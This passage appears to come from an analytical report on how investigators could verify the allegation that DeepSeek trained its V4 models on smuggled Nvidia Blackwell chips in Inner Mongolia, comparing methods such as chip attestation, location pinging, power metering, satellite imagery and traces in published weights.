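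The planned site is the better documented of the two. In April, DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab for people to manage a data centre from construction to operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Bloomberg reported the 1 GW plan on 30 July. A Chinese account of that report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), adds that another DeepSeek advert mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus but did not tie it to Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says DeepSeek has not acknowledged the Ulanqab project.

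The planned total of 160,000 Huawei chips was first reported in September. DeepSeek had no plan at the time to train models on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Huawei may take more than a year to fill the order, because shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit its 2026 output to the low hundreds of thousands of chips for all customers (Outlook Business).

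If an inspector visited DeepSeek's new Ulanqab campus in 2028 and found only Huawei Ascend chips, that would reveal nothing about the February allegation. The campus will not open until late 2027, so it can't have been used to train a model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. The chips there also would not show that DeepSeek has no Blackwells somewhere else.

The two sites could be close together, since the official named no city and DeepSeek plans to rent space from other companies as well as build its own. CnTechPost saw the April adverts as a sign that DeepSeek was moving towards managing physical computing directly. If that is right, the official's "data centre" may be a few rooms in another company's building.

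### What each method could establish

Most of the methods need DeepSeek's cooperation, or at least someone inside the building. The exceptions are those that use published weights, satellite images or records held outside China.

| Method | Access needed | Available here? | Strongest conclusion from a positive result | What a null result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Someone who passes a challenge to the chip | No | A particular genuine Blackwell answered | Nothing, since DeepSeek has no duty to answer |
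| Ping-based location verification | The same, plus a trusted landmark nearby | No | The chip was within a certain distance of the landmark | Nothing, since a slow or missing reply fits any location |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | DeepSeek's agreement to install it | No | A genuine Blackwell was reporting, with a rough location | Nothing, since a smuggler would not install it |
| Sales and shipping records | Files from sellers, carriers and customs | Partly | A shipment of particular chips went to China | The chips did not go, or the papers are false |
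| Hidden tracker | The shipment, before it leaves | Not publicly known | The tracker reached a particular building | No diversion, or someone found the tracker |
| Inspection abroad | Entry to the data centre that first received the chips | Possibly | Particular chips have gone | That site did not lose the chips checked |
| Inspection in Inner Mongolia | Entry to the right building | No | Particular Blackwells were there that day | DeepSeek never had them there, or moved them |
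| Telemetry | Trustworthy readings from the servers | No | The chips are doing work that looks like training | No training now, or a good disguise |
| Current probe | Entry to the server room | No | The same, for the chips with probes | The same, or the training is on other chips |
| Site power meter | Readings several times a second | No | Something at the site has a rhythm like training | No training, a small run or a smoothed load |
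| Satellite images | The address | Images yes, address no | A data centre of roughly a certain size was running | It was idle, or the wrong building |
| Rounding in a model's answers | The model's replies and reference systems | Partly | The kind of chip now running the model | The test cannot identify that chip |
| Trace of the starting weights | Published weights | Yes, and positive | A Blackwell created the starting weights | Another kind of chip did, or the trace is unreadable |
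| Rerunning part of the training | DeepSeek's data, code and saved copies | No | The kind of chip that did that part | The chip or some other setting was different |

The qualification "not publicly known" matters for several of these because an intelligence agency may have access that it will not disclose. The table covers only what an investigator could show to the public.

#### Starting abroad

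The most useful building to inspect may be in South-East Asia. If The Information's sources are right, Nvidia or its partners installed the servers there and probably recorded the serial numbers, the customer and the address. An investigator could take those records to the site and ask to see the chips. If thousands were missing, checking a small sample would expose the diversion.

That would prove only that the chips had left. The owner might claim to have sold them to another company, and the investigator would then have to trace the sale. To connect the chips to DeepSeek, somebody would need to find one of their serial numbers in DeepSeek's servers or purchase records.

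Old data from Fleet Intelligence probably won't help. Nvidia did not make the service generally available until May 2026, and the smugglers had allegedly dismantled the servers by December 2025.

#### An insider with a server

Attestation could work in Inner Mongolia if an employee at the data centre secretly helped. The employee could pass a fresh nonce to a server and bring out the signed reply, which would prove that they had access to a working Blackwell chip. If Nvidia could link the chip's identifier to a sale in Malaysia, investigators would also know where it came from.

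Because the signature would not show where the chip was when it answered, the investigator would also need to time its reply to a landmark server in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital. If the round trip took 1 millisecond after subtracting processing time, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres of the city, and therefore in China. But the investigator would need a trustworthy landmark server in a city that the Chinese authorities control, and the employee would be taking an enormous personal risk.

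#### Measuring the wrong month

An inspector who arrived now would be too late to measure V4's training, even with full access. A probe attached to a power cable in December could detect DeepSeek training another model, but it could not show what the chips were doing a year earlier.

Only records from the time could show past activity at the data centre. DeepSeek presumably has training logs, and the building's operator or the grid company may have kept detailed power readings, but an American investigator can't demand any of these. Satellite companies also keep old images, which are one of the few kinds of evidence about the past available without DeepSeek's permission.

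#### A small cluster in a large region

To use those images, an analyst needs to know which building to look at. Inner Mongolia had about a seventh of China's computing power in May 2026, most of it in a cluster of data-centre parks in Hohhot and Ulanqab (China Daily).

DeepSeek's Blackwells would be a tiny part of that. Unemployment Labs thinks V4-Pro may have needed 2,500 of them. At roughly 1.9 kW per chip, including other computing equipment, they would draw just under 5 MW. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment at VNET's Ulanqab campus alone can use 221 MW. The cluster would use about 2% of that, so it could fit into a corner of a large campus without visibly changing the cooling equipment outside.

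It would also be hard to detect from the campus's power supply, since 2% is far below the 20% share at which the simulated detector still worked. A meter on the supply to DeepSeek's own rooms would be more likely to detect it.

### How well the weights fit the smuggling story

The trace in the weights has already given a positive result, and it fits part of The Information's account. DeepSeek's V3 began training on Hopper chips and both V4 models on Blackwells, as one would expect if the company obtained Blackwells during 2025. If the two V4 models trained at the same time, Unemployment Labs' estimates for them add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips, which matches The Information's "several thousand".

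The match in numbers is weaker evidence than it looks because the study's estimates are uncertain. They range from 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro and from 250 to 4,500 for V4-Flash, so nearly any cluster described as "several thousand" chips would fit.

According to The Decoder, the smugglers relied on servers with eight chips, which are easier to transport and maintain. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which Nvidia's partners sell in such servers. But V4-Pro, the larger model, fits this account less well because it matches the GB200 or GB300, which mostly come in racks of 72 chips that weigh well over a tonne.

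Smugglers may have moved racks as well. In November, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported that such hardware had appeared in a Chinese data centre with ties to a former Megaspeed employee. That makes it more plausible that racks could have reached DeepSeek too, but it is not evidence that they did. The other obvious possibility is that DeepSeek rented the GB200s or GB300s in another country, at least to start V4-Pro.

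### What may lie behind the official's confidence

The official would not disclose the source, so the reasons for the government's confidence can only be inferred. The possible sources would support different parts of the claim.

An informant could be an engineer at DeepSeek, a smuggler or someone who works at the data centre. The Information found six people willing to talk, so American investigators could plausibly have found some too. But if they were the same people, the February statement repeats the testimony in the December article and adds much less evidence than it seems to.

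Intercepted messages could provide more complete evidence. If two engineers discussed a failed Blackwell in a particular building during a V4 training run, their conversation would indicate the type of chip, its location and its use. Shipping records, or the trackers that US authorities have reportedly hidden in some shipments, could show Blackwells going to Inner Mongolia, but not what they were used for there. Satellite images could support a claim about the building, but would be weak evidence that it contained Nvidia chips.

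The official's wording points slightly towards informants or intercepted messages as the source of the claim. In Reuters' account, the official was definite that Blackwells had trained the model, but said only that the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia. Someone relying on a tracker or an image would usually be surer of where the chips were than of what they were doing. This is weak evidence, though, because it rests on a reporter's paraphrase.

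Later evidence gives some reason to think the government had information behind its accusation. The official spoke two months before DeepSeek released V4's weights and nearly nine months before anyone published the trace in them. A model from Moonshot, the other company that officials accused, also turned out to match Blackwell.

How surprising would that be if the officials had simply guessed? The main findings from Unemployment Labs cover nine Chinese developers whose newest models matched either Blackwell or Hopper, and four of them matched Blackwell. If officials had picked two of the nine at random, the chance that both would be among those four is:

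4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6

So the result is encouraging but not remarkable. Officials may also have picked the most prominent developers, which were more likely to have the best chips anyway. And the two matches support only what officials said about the kind of chip, not what they said about Inner Mongolia.

### Whether DeepSeek possesses Blackwells

The public evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells is good, because the trace in the weights is very hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that it possesses them is weaker. The trace would look the same if DeepSeek had rented the chips, so the only evidence of possession comes from The Information's six sources and the US official, all unnamed.

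The best confirmation would be a serial number that an inspector or informant read from a working Blackwell in DeepSeek's servers, if Nvidia's records showed that it had sold that chip to a company in Malaysia. A signed reply from the same chip would rule out the possibility that someone had moved the serial number sticker from another chip. Purchase records or a smuggler's guilty plea that named DeepSeek as the customer would also be strong evidence.

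The claim that DeepSeek possesses Blackwell chips is much harder to refute. It could show that one building contained only H800s and Ascends, but it could have Blackwells in another. It would have to account for all the computing it has used, including enough hardware to have produced V4. Invoices showing that it rented the right chips from a foreign cloud company in the right months would remove the main reason to suspect that it owned Blackwells.

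### Whether the chips are in Inner Mongolia

The Inner Mongolia location is the least supported part of the allegation. The public evidence for it is one unnamed official who said "likely", and later articles that repeat the claim do not strengthen it. The Information places the reassembled servers in China, which gives some support for the country but not the region.

Whether anyone broke the law also depends mostly on where the chips were. If DeepSeek had B200s in Inner Mongolia without a licence, someone violated the export controls. If it rented them from a company in Malaysia, the rental may well have been lawful, because it came before BIS's remote-access rule.

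Confirmation would require an inspection of the right building, a fast signed reply from the chips to a nearby landmark, or a verifiable photograph of serial numbers in an identifiable room. If the government named the building, analysts could check whether it was running in late 2025, which would strengthen the government's case a little without exposing an informant.

To refute the claim, DeepSeek would have to show that the chips were somewhere else. A foreign cloud company could show this fairly easily with signed replies from its chips and records of what DeepSeek rented. Showing that a room in Inner Mongolia is empty would be much less convincing, because DeepSeek has had at least nine months since the official's statement to move the servers.

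### Whether Blackwells trained V4

The public evidence that the chips are training models is stronger than the evidence of where they are, but it is still incomplete. A Blackwell almost certainly created the starting weights of both models, and developers usually train a model on the same kind of chip that created its starting weights. The official and The Information's sources also said that DeepSeek was using Blackwells for its next model. However, DeepSeek already had enough H800s to train V4-Pro without Blackwells.

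An auditor could answer most of the question with genuine training logs, and could guard against forged ones by rerunning parts of the training on each kind of chip.

DeepSeek could use the same test to clear itself. It would first give the auditor a hash of every copy of the model saved during training, so that it couldn't change them later. The auditor would then choose stretches of the training at random and rerun them on H800s. If Blackwells had done 5% of the stretches, 59 random choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the H800s failed to reproduce. The auditor wouldn't have to visit Inner Mongolia, but DeepSeek would have to show it the training data and code, which the company has good commercial reasons to keep secret even if the allegation is false.
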